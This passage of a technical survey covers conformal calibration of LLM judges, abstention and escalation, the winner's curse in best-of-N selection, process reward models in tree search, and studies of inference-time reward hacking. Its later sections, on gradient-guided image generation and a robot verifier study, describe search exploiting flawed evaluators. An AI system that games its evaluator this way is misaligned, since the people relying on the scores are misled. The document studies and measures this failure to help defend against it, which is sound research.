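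3. Choose a tolerable failure rate α, sort the nonconformity scores, and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The lower bound for a new answer is its proxy score minus q.

Suppose the overestimates for ten calibration answers, in increasing order, are −1.2, −0.8, −0.5, −0.3, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.9. With α = 0.2, the position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so q is the ninth value, 1.1. A new answer with a proxy score of 6.0 then has a lower bound of 6.0 − 1.1 = 4.9.

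The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the eleven answers is equally likely, as it is when all eleven are independent draws from one source. The new answer's overestimate is then equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks. The bound holds if it takes one of the nine lowest, which happens 9/11 (82%) of the time. With α = 0.1, q is 1.9 and the bound is 4.1, which holds 91% of the time. With α = 0.05, the method would need an eleventh calibration value, but there are only ten, so it gives no finite bound. A finite bound at that failure rate requires at least 19 calibration answers.

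These percentages are averages over both calibration sets and new answers. With α = 0.2, about 15% of ten-answer calibration sets produce a bound that holds for less than 70% of new answers. With 1,000 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the bound usually holds for 88% to 92% of new answers.

Subtracting the same q from every score doesn't change the ranking, so the bound can show whether the top candidate is good enough to return but can't help find a better one. Dividing each overestimate by an uncertainty estimate before sorting can make the width vary between candidates. *Beyond Heuristics*, a paper on predicting chemical activity, builds its intervals this way. The lower bound becomes score − q × uncertainty, which is the familiar penalty with λ = q. Calibration sets λ so that the bound holds often enough, which may not be the value that selects the best answers.

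### Intervals for judge ratings

Sheng and colleagues compared nine interval methods on three LLM judges, which rated summaries and written reasoning from 1 to 5. They treated human ratings as the truth and aimed for intervals that contained the human rating 90% of the time. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. The table gives the average interval width, and how often the interval contained the human rating, for three of the methods with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

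| Method | Summaries, consistency | Summaries, coherence | Reasoning on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2CCP | 0.69, 90.9% | 2.62, 89.6% | 2.15, 85.1% |
| CQR | 1.15, 94.2% | 2.87, 93.2% | 3.53, 95.7% |
| CHR | 0.67, 89.0% | 2.41, 83.0% | 1.98, 78.7% |

On GSM8K, CQR met the target with intervals that covered almost the whole four-point range, and the other two methods missed the target. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning datasets, with about 200 examples each, were too small for good calibration. A small calibration set can make coverage more variable, but the conformal guarantee holds on average for any calibration size, so size alone should not lower average coverage to 79%. Some of the methods, as run, probably violated the theorem's conditions, for example by using the same answers to fit the interval model and to calibrate it.

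Moving the ends of each interval to possible ratings increased coverage, from 86.0% to 95.5% for one method on one reasoning dataset. For example, the interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the rating 3, but moving its ends to 2 and 4 adds those two ratings.

Sheng and colleagues also tried replacing the judge's rating with the interval's midpoint. For the fluency of summaries, this reduced the mean squared error from 3.41 with the judge's probability-weighted rating to 0.44, but the rank correlation with human ratings barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.33. The midpoint therefore corrected the judge's tendency to rate everything too low or too high. That does little to help choose among candidates, which depends only on their order.

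### Accepting some judgments and withholding others

Often a system only has to decide whether to act on a verdict. In selective judging, it accepts the verdict if an uncertainty measure is below a threshold t, and otherwise abstains. Conformal risk control sets such thresholds from labelled cases. In the version that *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses, each case has a loss between 0 and B that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The developer picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

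(total loss on n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on a new exchangeable case is then at most α. The added B allows for the worst that the new case could contribute.

If the loss is 1 for accepting a wrong verdict and 0 otherwise, this limits wrong acceptances as a share of all cases. A judge that accepts 20 verdicts out of 100, 9 of them wrong, has an average loss of 9%, but 45% of its accepted verdicts are wrong. Anyone who acts on the verdicts needs a limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts, which is harder to control because it can rise or fall as the threshold tightens.

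*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets such a limit for judges that compare two answers. The method measures confidence by prompting a model to act as several annotators, each with its own set of examples, and recording how far they agree. It then tests confidence thresholds from strictest to loosest. At each threshold it computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted calibration verdicts, and it stops when the bound exceeds the target. For a 10% target and 90% confidence, a threshold with no errors passes only if it has at least 22 accepted verdicts, and a threshold with 100 accepted verdicts passes with up to 5 errors.

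When a cheap judge abstains, the system passes the pair of responses to a stronger one. Jung and colleagues tested this cascade on part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human comparisons between chatbots, where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people. The cascade gave a verdict on almost 80% of the pairs and guaranteed more than 80% agreement on those, even though it relied partly on models as small as Mistral 7B.

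Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, aim to accept more pairs with a cheaper signal and a looser rule. The signal asks the judge about each pair twice, in both orders, and averages the two probabilities that answer A is better. A judge that gives 0.9 to A in both orders averages 0.9. A judge that gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first averages 0.5, the most uncertain value possible. The rule picks the loosest threshold at which

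(errors among accepted calibration verdicts + 1) / (number accepted) ≤ α.

For a 10% target it needs only 10 accepted verdicts without an error, and it tolerates 9 errors in 100.

The researchers tested it on 2,000 pairs from each of three human preference datasets. They used half the pairs for calibration and repeated the random split 1,000 times. The table shows results for the smallest and largest of their four judges at a 10% target.

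| Pairs from | Judge | Error on all pairs | Share accepted | Error on accepted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Qwen2.5 7B | 26.2% | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| MT-Bench | Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
| RewardBench | Qwen2.5 7B | 19.3% | 59.4% | 9.9% |
| RewardBench | Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0% | 93.5% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Qwen2.5 7B | 23.4% | 43.0% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Llama 3.1 70B | 19.0% | 58.3% | 9.9% |

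A strict target leaves little to act on. At 5% on MT-Bench, the system accepted 1.8% of pairs with Qwen and 7.2% with Llama.

The error rates stayed on target, but the theorem behind them covers cases where the guarantee fails. Suppose a judge is wrong on 15% of pairs and its uncertainty is unrelated to its errors. Then 15% of the accepted verdicts are wrong, whichever pairs the system accepts. But in about 20% of calibration sets, the judge is right on all ten of the least uncertain pairs. That satisfies the rule at a 10% target, so the system accepts verdicts it should withhold. This matters little with 1,000 calibration pairs and an informative uncertainty signal, as in the experiments. With a few dozen labels or a poor signal, the stricter test of Jung and colleagues is safer because it limits the chance of choosing a bad threshold.

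### From pairs to many candidates

A guarantee for pairwise comparisons does not carry over to best-of-N selection. In a knockout among 16 candidates, the best one has to win four comparisons. If each comparison is independently right 90% of the time, the best candidate wins all four only 66% of the time. The pairs in later rounds are also closer in quality than the calibration pairs, so accuracy there may be below 90%.

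Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, have the judge evaluate 5 to 20 candidates at once. On each calibration prompt, the method records where the judge ranks the answer people preferred. If that answer is in the top three often enough, a conformal step keeps the top three on new prompts. The system then returns the judge's top choice if its lead over the rest of the shortlist is large enough, and otherwise abstains. If each step is allowed to fail 10% of the time, the overall target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement on accepted prompts. This combined guarantee assumes that the shortlist misses the preferred answer less often when the judge is more confident.

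With ten candidates and GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, agreement without abstention was 54% to 60% across four datasets. The two-step method accepted 64% to 72% of prompts and met the target in 95% to 97% of random splits. A single threshold with the same confidence measure accepted 50% to 58% and met the target in 72% to 79%. Li and colleagues say the difference arises because higher confidence no longer reliably means higher agreement when there are many candidates. They argue that the method of Jung and colleagues requires this monotonic relationship. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* raises the same concern and trains a dedicated confidence estimator.

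The explanation is incomplete. Testing thresholds in a fixed order is valid even without monotonicity, because the procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the test limits the probability of that. A disordered confidence measure should make the system stop early and accept less, without breaking the guarantee.

The reported figures also conflict. On one dataset, single-threshold agreement averaged 86% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With any distribution, at most about 8% of splits could fall below 81%, but the stated success rate implies that 21% did. The success rates are therefore weak evidence for the method, although shortlisting remains a reasonable idea.

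### Why returning the winner breaks the promise

Conformal guarantees apply to a typical case from the calibration source, so they need not hold for the candidate that best-of-N selects for its high score. Suppose that each of 64 candidates has a 10% chance of being worth less than its lower bound. On average, 6.4 candidates will fall below their bounds, and if the errors are independent, at least one will do so 99.9% of the time. Selecting the top score favours these candidates because overestimated candidates are more likely to score highest, an effect known as the winner's curse.

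The table shows how often a 90% lower bound holds for the winner, if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| N | All candidates equally good | True reward varies as much as the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 74% |
| 16 | 19% | 52% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 32% |

The problem also affects ordinary confidence intervals. The first example in the review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) is an interval that loses its coverage when it is computed for the candidate with the highest measurement.

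### Restoring coverage after selection

The simplest fix is to calibrate on winners, the answers the system returns. The developer runs the system on each calibration prompt at the N it will use in deployment, labels only the winner, and computes q from those labels. Winners on new prompts are then exchangeable with winners on calibration prompts. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) proves a more general result that covers several rounds of selection and allows the developer to refit the score between rounds.

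This repair still takes one label per prompt, but it lowers the bound. In the equal-quality example at N = 64, q rises from 1.28 to 2.94 standard deviations of the error. The bound also applies only to that combination of N, evaluator and base model, so if a controller changes N from prompt to prompt, the developer must run the controller on the calibration prompts.

The developer can also make the bounds hold for all candidates at once. Splitting a 10% failure rate equally among 64 candidates allows each one 0.16%, and a finite bound then needs at least 639 labelled answers. Alternatively, the developer can label all 64 candidates for each calibration prompt and use the largest overestimate among them as the nonconformity score. The resulting bound covers whichever candidate the system returns, so the selection rule can change without a new calibration, but each calibration prompt needs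 64 labels.

A developer who has labels only for ordinary base-model answers can reweight those answers. Weighted conformal prediction, which *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* describes, weights each calibration case by the ratio of its likelihood in deployment to its likelihood in the calibration data. Developers usually have to estimate this ratio. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* estimates it using unlabelled data from the old and new hospitals.

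For best-of-N, the ratio does not have to be estimated, because it equals N u^(N−1) for an answer at quantile u. But at N = 64 the weight falls on so few answers that 1,000 labelled answers are equivalent to about 31 equally weighted ones. A winner at the very top of the ranking needs roughly 576 labels to get a finite 90% bound. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) presents a related method that uses labelled base-model samples to set a factuality filter for a different sampler. The method controls the error of a sampler built from a finite number of draws, and the guarantee extends to the ideal sampler only as that number grows.

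Ordinary reweighting assumes that the shift does not depend on the labelled data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) generalizes conformal prediction so that its sets stay valid when the shift does depend on that data, because a model trained on it chooses which molecules to test next. Best-of-N with a frozen evaluator and a separate calibration set doesn't create this dependence, but repeatedly retraining the evaluator on labelled winners does.

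### Average coverage and the individual prompt

Even after these repairs, the guarantee is an average over prompts. Suppose 90% of prompts are familiar and the bound holds on 98% of them, while on the unfamiliar 10% it holds only 18% of the time. The average is 90%, but the bound usually fails on the unfamiliar prompts, which are the ones the controller is meant to handle. *Beyond Heuristics* similarly warns that its chemical predictions could be too cautious for drug-like compounds and too confident for environmental contaminants while the overall figure looks right.

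Calibrating on winners does not remove this limit, because the resulting intervals are valid only on average over all the winners a procedure might produce. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) distinguishes such intervals from ones that are valid for the winners the procedure actually chose.

A developer can calibrate separately for groups that can be identified at runtime, such as programming and chat, but this requires more labels. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) trains a model to estimate coverage at each input, so that a system can flag inputs where the estimate is well below the target. A controller could use that estimate as a reliability signal, but the estimate is an ordinary learned prediction and is likely to be poor on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has labeled.

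### After abstaining: retrieval and stronger checks

A system that abstains still needs a next step, and choosing at random can be worse than using the judge's rejected verdict. In the MT-Bench results for Llama 3.1 70B, the judge was wrong on 23.3% of all pairs and on 9.8% of the 54.3% that the system accepted. It was therefore wrong on about 39% of the rejected pairs, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

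Escalation instead gives the judge better evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge's uncertainty is above a first threshold, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If uncertainty is still above a second threshold, the system abstains. The table shows the share of verdicts accepted at a 20% error target, for answers written by Qwen3 8B.

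| Questions | Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 14B | 87% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3 8B | 7% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 85% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3 4B | 0% | 14% |

Searching raised the judge's uncertainty in 14–29% of cases, and the second threshold catches those. The measured error stayed at or below the target in every configuration. When the researchers repeated the searches three months later, most of the top results had changed, but the old thresholds still kept error rates within the targets.

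The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the system searches for the best pair among up to a million. Badshah and colleagues also report a conservative version that corrects for this search. With a million pairs, a 20% target and 95% confidence, the correction raises the number of error-free verdicts needed from 14 to 76.

The target also poses a problem for selection, because it limits errors across all accepted verdicts, including "incorrect" ones, while a system would return only answers the judge passes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a judge passes 150 answers, of which 70 are correct. It has passed 80 wrong answers and rejected 30 correct ones, an error rate of 11%. But 53% of the answers it passed are wrong.

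If an expensive check is available, such as a full test suite, the system can use the evaluator only to decide what to check. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out when a check is worth its price. Let h(s) be the chance that a candidate with proxy score s passes the verifier, c_g the cost of generating and scoring a candidate, and c_v the cost of verifying one. The cheapest policy verifies a candidate when h(s) exceeds a break-even chance τ, which solves

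c_v × average of max(h(s) − τ, 0) = τ × c_g.

The expected cost of finding a verified answer is then c_v/τ. Suppose a check costs ten times as much as generating a candidate, 10% of candidates have high scores and pass half the time, and the rest pass 5% of the time. Then τ is 0.25, so the system should check only the high scorers, and the expected cost equals that of generating 40 candidates. Checking every candidate would raise this to about 116. If a check costs the same as generating a candidate, τ falls to 0.0475 and checking everything is best.

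In practice, h is unknown for a new prompt. ADAP, the paper's algorithm, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. It works in rounds of growing cost. In each round it draws new candidates, ranks them by score together with the earlier unchecked ones, and verifies the top ones, stopping as soon as one passes. Dughmi and colleagues prove that its expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy when h is known. The constant is large, but no algorithm can guarantee any fixed multiple without some assumption about how scores relate to passing.

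Experiments compared ADAP with policies that draw and check a fixed number of candidates on every problem, using 27 competition mathematics problems and 83 programming problems. Each check used ten times the resources of a candidate. Among the fixed policies that solved every problem, the most efficient used 2.9 times as many resources as ADAP on mathematics and 5.5 times as many on programming. With the same average resources as ADAP, the best fixed policy succeeded in 74% of mathematics trials and 88% of programming trials. The test left out 33 of the original 60 mathematics problems because none of the 512 answers sampled for each was correct. ADAP would need a resource limit in deployment, where nobody knows which problems are solvable.

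Reward hacking violates ADAP's assumption because the highest-scoring answers are then overrated. The system would check those answers first and the verifier would reject them, so the evaluator's mistakes would cost money without reaching the user. Wrong answers would still reach the user if the verifier accepted them, as the weak tests did in the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues.

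## Search and steering during generation

When a verifier rejects a finished answer, the system loses only the compute spent on the check and can move on to the next candidate. Mistakes are harder to undo when an evaluator guides an answer the base model is still writing, because every later step builds on earlier choices.

For reasoning tasks, the evaluator is usually a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. Developers can train it on steps that people have labeled by hand, or they can have a language model continue from each step several times and use how often it reaches the known answer as the label. Many developers therefore read a PRM's score as the chance that continuing from that step will reach a correct answer.

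Beam search keeps K partial solutions. The base model writes M possible next steps for each, a process reward model (PRM) scores all K × M results, and the search keeps the best K. With K = M = 8, the PRM ranks 64 candidates at every step. Other kinds of tree search can return to branches they set aside earlier.

Selection pressure compounds with each step of such a search. Suppose a system writes four versions of each step and keeps the one with the highest score. Over ten steps, it generates about as much text as best-of-4 on whole answers. But each choice can make a step up to four times as likely as under the base model, so a whole answer can become up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely. The KL divergence from the base model can reach 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 nats, which is the upper bound for best-of-N at N ≈ 1,600.

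### Why errors compound

Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, give a simple model of the damage. At each of T steps, there is a probability u that the candidates include one unlike the PRM's training data. When that happens, the PRM picks a wrong candidate with probability at least w, and each wrong pick lowers the chance of final success by at least d. Then

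final accuracy ≤ starting chance of success − T × u × w × d.

With u = 0.2, w = 0.25 and d = 0.3, the loss is at least 15 percentage points after ten steps and at least 30 after twenty. The loss cannot keep growing at this rate, because another bad choice does little harm to a solution that is already wrong. The model also assumes that the PRM is never wrong on familiar steps, so it leaves out biases the PRM learned from its training data.

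Beam search is also weaker because it discards partial solutions permanently. One low score can remove a clumsy beginning that would have led to a correct answer, whereas best-of-N keeps every candidate until the evaluator scores the finished versions.

### How far process reward models overstate success

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured how well PRM scores match actual success rates. They had six language models write solutions to mathematics problems and generated eight continuations from the end of each step. They used the share of correct continuations as the true chance of success. The problems came from MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a much harder competition with 60 problems over the two years.

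The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual success rates for a leading open PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, before and after recalibration.

| Model writing the solutions | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 9.4 | 23.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.8 | 8.6 | 35.5 | 9.8 |
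| R1-Qwen 7B | 11.0 | 8.6 | 50.8 | 6.9 |

Most of the errors were overestimates. Some arise because developers read the score as the chance of success, which depends on which model continues the solution, and the PRM is not given that information. Overestimates may not change the ranking of candidates, but they matter when a system uses the score to decide how much to search.

Park and colleagues recalibrated the PRM separately for each language model, using 500 training problems. They used quantile regression to predict a cautious lower estimate of the success rate instead of an average. For the 10% quantile, the training loss is 0.1 × the error when the prediction is too low and 0.9 × the error when it is too high. This penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the PRM learns to predict a value that the true success rate exceeds about 90% of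 the time.

The tiny remaining gap for Llama 3.2 1B on AIME is weak evidence that the PRM is reliable. The model solves about 0.4% of the problems, so a PRM that always predicted zero would do about as well.

The recalibrated estimate p then sets the number of samples for each problem:

N = log(1 − target) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

N is the number of samples needed for at least one to be correct with the target probability. With a target of 99%, N is 7 when each sample has a probability p = 0.5 of being correct, and 44 when p = 0.1. Park and colleagues used the 10% quantile for p and capped N at 64.

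| Base model and test | One sample | Best-of-64 | N set per problem | Average N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 8.9% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 58 |
| R1-Qwen 7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 62 |

On MATH-500, the rule used a third to three quarters fewer samples and lowered accuracy by one or two points. The AIME results are too noisy to interpret, since accuracy moved by 7 to 9 points in opposite directions while N hardly changed. With the original PRM, the rule drew barely more than one sample per problem on both tests, and accuracy was no better than with a single sample. To decide how many samples to draw, the rule used the PRM's score for the question before the base model had written any steps. The very high scores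 may have meant only that there were no mistakes yet.

A similar rule applied to beam search sometimes outperformed the full search. R1-Llama 8B solved 67.3% of MATH-500 problems with one sample and 70.2% with a fixed beam search, but 85.4% when the rule narrowed the search to 40% of the usual budget. The gain may have come from less selection, which would give the PRM fewer chances to go wrong, or from the recalibrated scores that the adaptive search also used. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

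### Hard problems and unsound evaluators

Park and colleagues' sampling rule assumes that the process reward model (PRM) can always pick out a correct answer if there is one. Under that assumption, a low chance of success means only that the problem is hard, and more search is the right response. But if the evaluator is unsound, more search makes the results worse.

Suppose that a fraction p of the base model's answers are correct, and a fraction f are wrong but score above every correct answer. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if it draws at least one correct answer and no overrated ones, which happens with probability

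(1 − f)^N − (1 − f − p)^N.

The table applies the rule, with its 99% target and its cap of 64, to four invented problems.

| Problem and evaluator | p | f | N under the rule | Accuracy at that N | Best N up to 64 | Accuracy at best N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, sound | 60% | 0% | 6 | 99.6% | 64 | Almost 100% |
| Easy, unsound | 60% | 20% | 6 | 26% | 1 or 2 | 60% |
| Hard, sound | 5% | 0% | 64 | 96% | 64 | 96% |
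| Hard, unsound | 5% | 20% | 64 | Under 0.1% | 4 | 9% |

The rule chooses 64 samples for both hard problems because it depends only on p, but the best number is 64 for one and 4 for the other, so calibrating p perfectly would not help.

A cautious estimate can even push the number of samples, N, in the wrong direction. Suppose the PRM's middle estimate is 0.5 for two problems, but its 10% quantile might be 0.4 on the familiar one and 0.1 on the unfamiliar one. The system would then draw 10 samples for the familiar problem and 44 for the unfamiliar one, relying more heavily on the evaluator where its estimate is less certain. This is reasonable if the aim is to generate at least one correct answer, but not if the same PRM has to pick that answer out of the samples. Park and colleagues give the hardest problems the most samples, which they call an optimistic choice, and mention admitting ignorance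 or switching to a stronger model as alternatives.

Song and colleagues describe a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They use Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the PRM and scores the same partial solution several times. If r is the estimated chance of success in each pass, then

total variance = average of r(1 − r) + variance of r.

If every pass gives 0.5, the total is 0.25, all of it in the first term. The PRM's estimate is stable, but the solution could be right or wrong. If half the passes give 0.1 and half give 0.9, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it comes from disagreement between passes. A controller that used only the average would treat the two cases alike, while one that used both terms could search more in the first case and less in the second. The method still fails if every pass gives the same wrong score.

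### Using the evaluator's uncertainty in the search

Dropout can reveal uncertainty in a process reward model's scores. In one real beam search, the model gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct step. The scores' standard deviation across dropout passes was about 0.18 for the wrong step and 0.03 for the correct one. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score would put the correct step ahead, 0.73 to 0.67.

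Song and colleagues use uncertainty to choose which candidates to score again, rather than subtracting it. Their search spends extra dropout passes on uncertain candidates whose scores are close to that of the best familiar candidate, then generates more continuations for candidates with higher average scores. An extra pass takes little time, since generating one reasoning step takes as long as about 18 passes.

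The proof that this slows the build-up of errors assumes that the average score over passes equals the true reward. More passes reduce random noise, but if the wrong step's average really is about 0.85, scoring it again does not correct the mistake.

A second version adds a controller that changes six settings at each step, including how much to generate and how sharply to favor high scores. Its inputs are the average and spread of the scores, the PRM's uncertainty, the depth of the search and the remaining budget. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning to solve problems with little computation. On MATH-500 with matched budgets, the version with fixed settings beat best-of-N and ordinary beam search, and the controller beat the fixed settings in most configurations. Because the controller receives the PRM's uncertainty, it can respond to an unreliable evaluator, but the improvement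 could also come from its information about depth and budget.

*Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) makes candidate selection depend on the value model's uncertainty. The value model predicts whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, and has ten slightly different output layers. The search forms a random mixture of these layers and selects the candidate with the highest score under that mixture. It repeats this with new mixtures until it has enough different candidates. The more the layers' predictions differ, the more random the selection becomes, so selection pressure falls without a separate controller.

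They tested this with Mistral 7B on GSM8K. The table shows coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct final solution.

| Method | 1 final solution | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, no search | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Search with an ordinary value model | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Search with uncertainty | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

With 16 final solutions, ordinary search found correct answers to fewer problems than independent sampling did, although it generated eight candidates for every one it kept. Raising the number of candidates per step from 32 to 256 made ordinary search worse, and using uncertainty at 256 improved coverage by 5.5 points.

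When the system returned only one solution, however, coverage was 7.6 points lower than with ordinary search. Part of the benefit may come from randomness in general. The researchers compared their rule with deterministic ways of using uncertainty, but not with a fixed amount of random selection. They report that using uncertainty was ineffective on the harder MATH problems, where the value model performed poorly, and that a confident prediction can still be wrong.

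### Effort that depends on position or on the generator

Other methods vary the amount of search for reasons unrelated to the evaluator's reliability. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) divides an answer into blocks of equal length and writes several versions of each. Its preferred schedule for four blocks writes 6, 3, 2 and 1 versions rather than three of each, on the theory that the opening determines much of what follows. With Llama 3.1 8B on prompts about avoiding harm, answers from this kind of schedule beat an ordinary answer 78.0% of the time, compared with 68.7% for best-of-30 on the same budget.

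Front-loading also lowers the total selection pressure. The even schedule can make an answer up to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as likely, and the front-loaded one up to 6 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 36 times. But reversing the front-loaded schedule also gives 36, and schedules that put most of the effort at the end did worst, so the position of the effort matters and lower total pressure does not explain the result.

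The schedule is the same for every prompt, whether or not the evaluator is reliable on it. It applies the most pressure at the start of generation, when the evaluator has the least text to score. Quamar and colleagues note that other tasks may need a different schedule, for example if a program's final return statement matters most.

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, adjust the search at each step according to how much the candidate next steps differ. If the candidates are nearly identical, the system keeps fewer of them and generates fewer continuations. With Qwen3 32B on MATH-500, this reduced the tokens generated by one tree search from about 134,000 per problem to 14,000, while accuracy went from 88% to 89%. The method measures the base model's uncertainty, so the system still applies the full search if the candidates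 differ widely and the evaluator is wrong about them.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) also uses the base model's uncertainty, but to trigger stronger steering. When the probabilities for the next token are widely spread, the system uses the reward model's gradient to find tokens that should raise the score. It tries inserting several of them and keeps the highest-scoring continuation. Lin and Zhang report that this resists reward hacking better than sampling-based methods do. The trigger itself offers no protection, because if an unfamiliar topic makes both the base model and the reward model unreliable, the system steers most where the reward model's scores are least accurate.

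### Gradient guidance of image models

A gradient shows which small changes to an output would raise its score fastest. Following it can lead to outputs that the base model would almost never produce by itself, so the limit on how often best-of-N can return a rare type of output does not apply.

Image generators, for example, turn random noise into a picture, so a system can adjust the starting noise step by step to raise the picture's score. In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied one such method, direct noise optimization, to the image model SDXL. The evaluator was PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. Over 30 steps, the scores of four example images rose from 21.8–23.5 to 25.1–26.8, while unnatural patterns spread through the fine textures and the images collapsed.

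The average gain was about 3.4 points. In a separate test on other prompts, best-of-200 gained 2.6 points over an ordinary image. This suggests that gradient guidance can apply more pressure in 30 steps than choosing the best of 200 finished images. The method already included a term meant to keep the noise realistic, but it did not prevent the collapse. The evidence is thin because it consists of four images chosen by a competing method's developers, and no people rated them.

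One method limits the search by keeping the fine detail of the starting noise fixed and varying only its coarse structure, which mostly determines composition. When it optimized for one reward model, its scores from four others generally stayed above those of competing methods. This makes it less likely that the search exploited a quirk of one evaluator, but at least three of the five evaluators build on the same image-and-text model, CLIP, and may share its errors. Fixing the fine detail also doesn't protect against an evaluator's bias about composition, such as a preference for centered subjects.

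### A robot study with controlled verifier errors

The effects of repeated selection are easier to measure in robotics, because a simulator can show what each chosen action would do. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They tested 60 simulated task cases, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching a person's hand, and ran each case ten times.

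At each decision, the model proposed N short sequences of movements, with N from 1 to 75. A verifier simulated the next five control steps of each proposal and scored it, weighting safety and task progress equally. The robot carried out the top-scoring proposal and then chose again, up to 40 times in a run.

The researchers introduced three errors into the verifier's simulation, one at a time. One added noise of about 10 cm to predicted object positions, and the other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. They then rescored the chosen actions in an accurate simulator. Safe completion means finishing the task without breaking any safety rule.

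| Verifier | N | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Imperfect, average of the three errors | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Position noise | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, searching with a flawed verifier still beat no search. It achieved about half of the perfect verifier's improvement in safe completion but only a fifth of its reduction in violations.

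More search made results worse in some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near people, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The same comparison with 18 runs per case instead of ten showed a drop in safe completion from 77% to 64%. In one banana-placing task, violations rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50.

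Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often. The fall from 82% to 70% also doesn't meet the strict definition of inference-time reward hacking, because the average predicted score fell too. The easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks with position noise gave a clearer case. As N increased from 30 to 75, the predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the accurate score fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completion fell from 32% to 20%.

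#### Unsafe actions that the verifier predicted safe

A verifier can select an unsafe action because progress on the task outweighs a predicted violation, or because it fails to predict the violation. To isolate the second case, the researchers applied a stricter rule to saved decisions from the runs with position noise. The rule discarded every action that the verifier predicted to be unsafe and chose the one with the most progress from the rest. The number of unsafe choices rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

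Some of that increase may come from the counting method. At N = 5, the count left out 268 decisions in which the verifier predicted no safe action. Those were probably dangerous situations, and they entered the count at larger N. But mistakes also became more common under the other two errors, where the count left out no decisions. They rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. A filter that uses the verifier's own predictions cannot catch these actions, so detecting them requires other evidence.

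#### Soft selection and new weights

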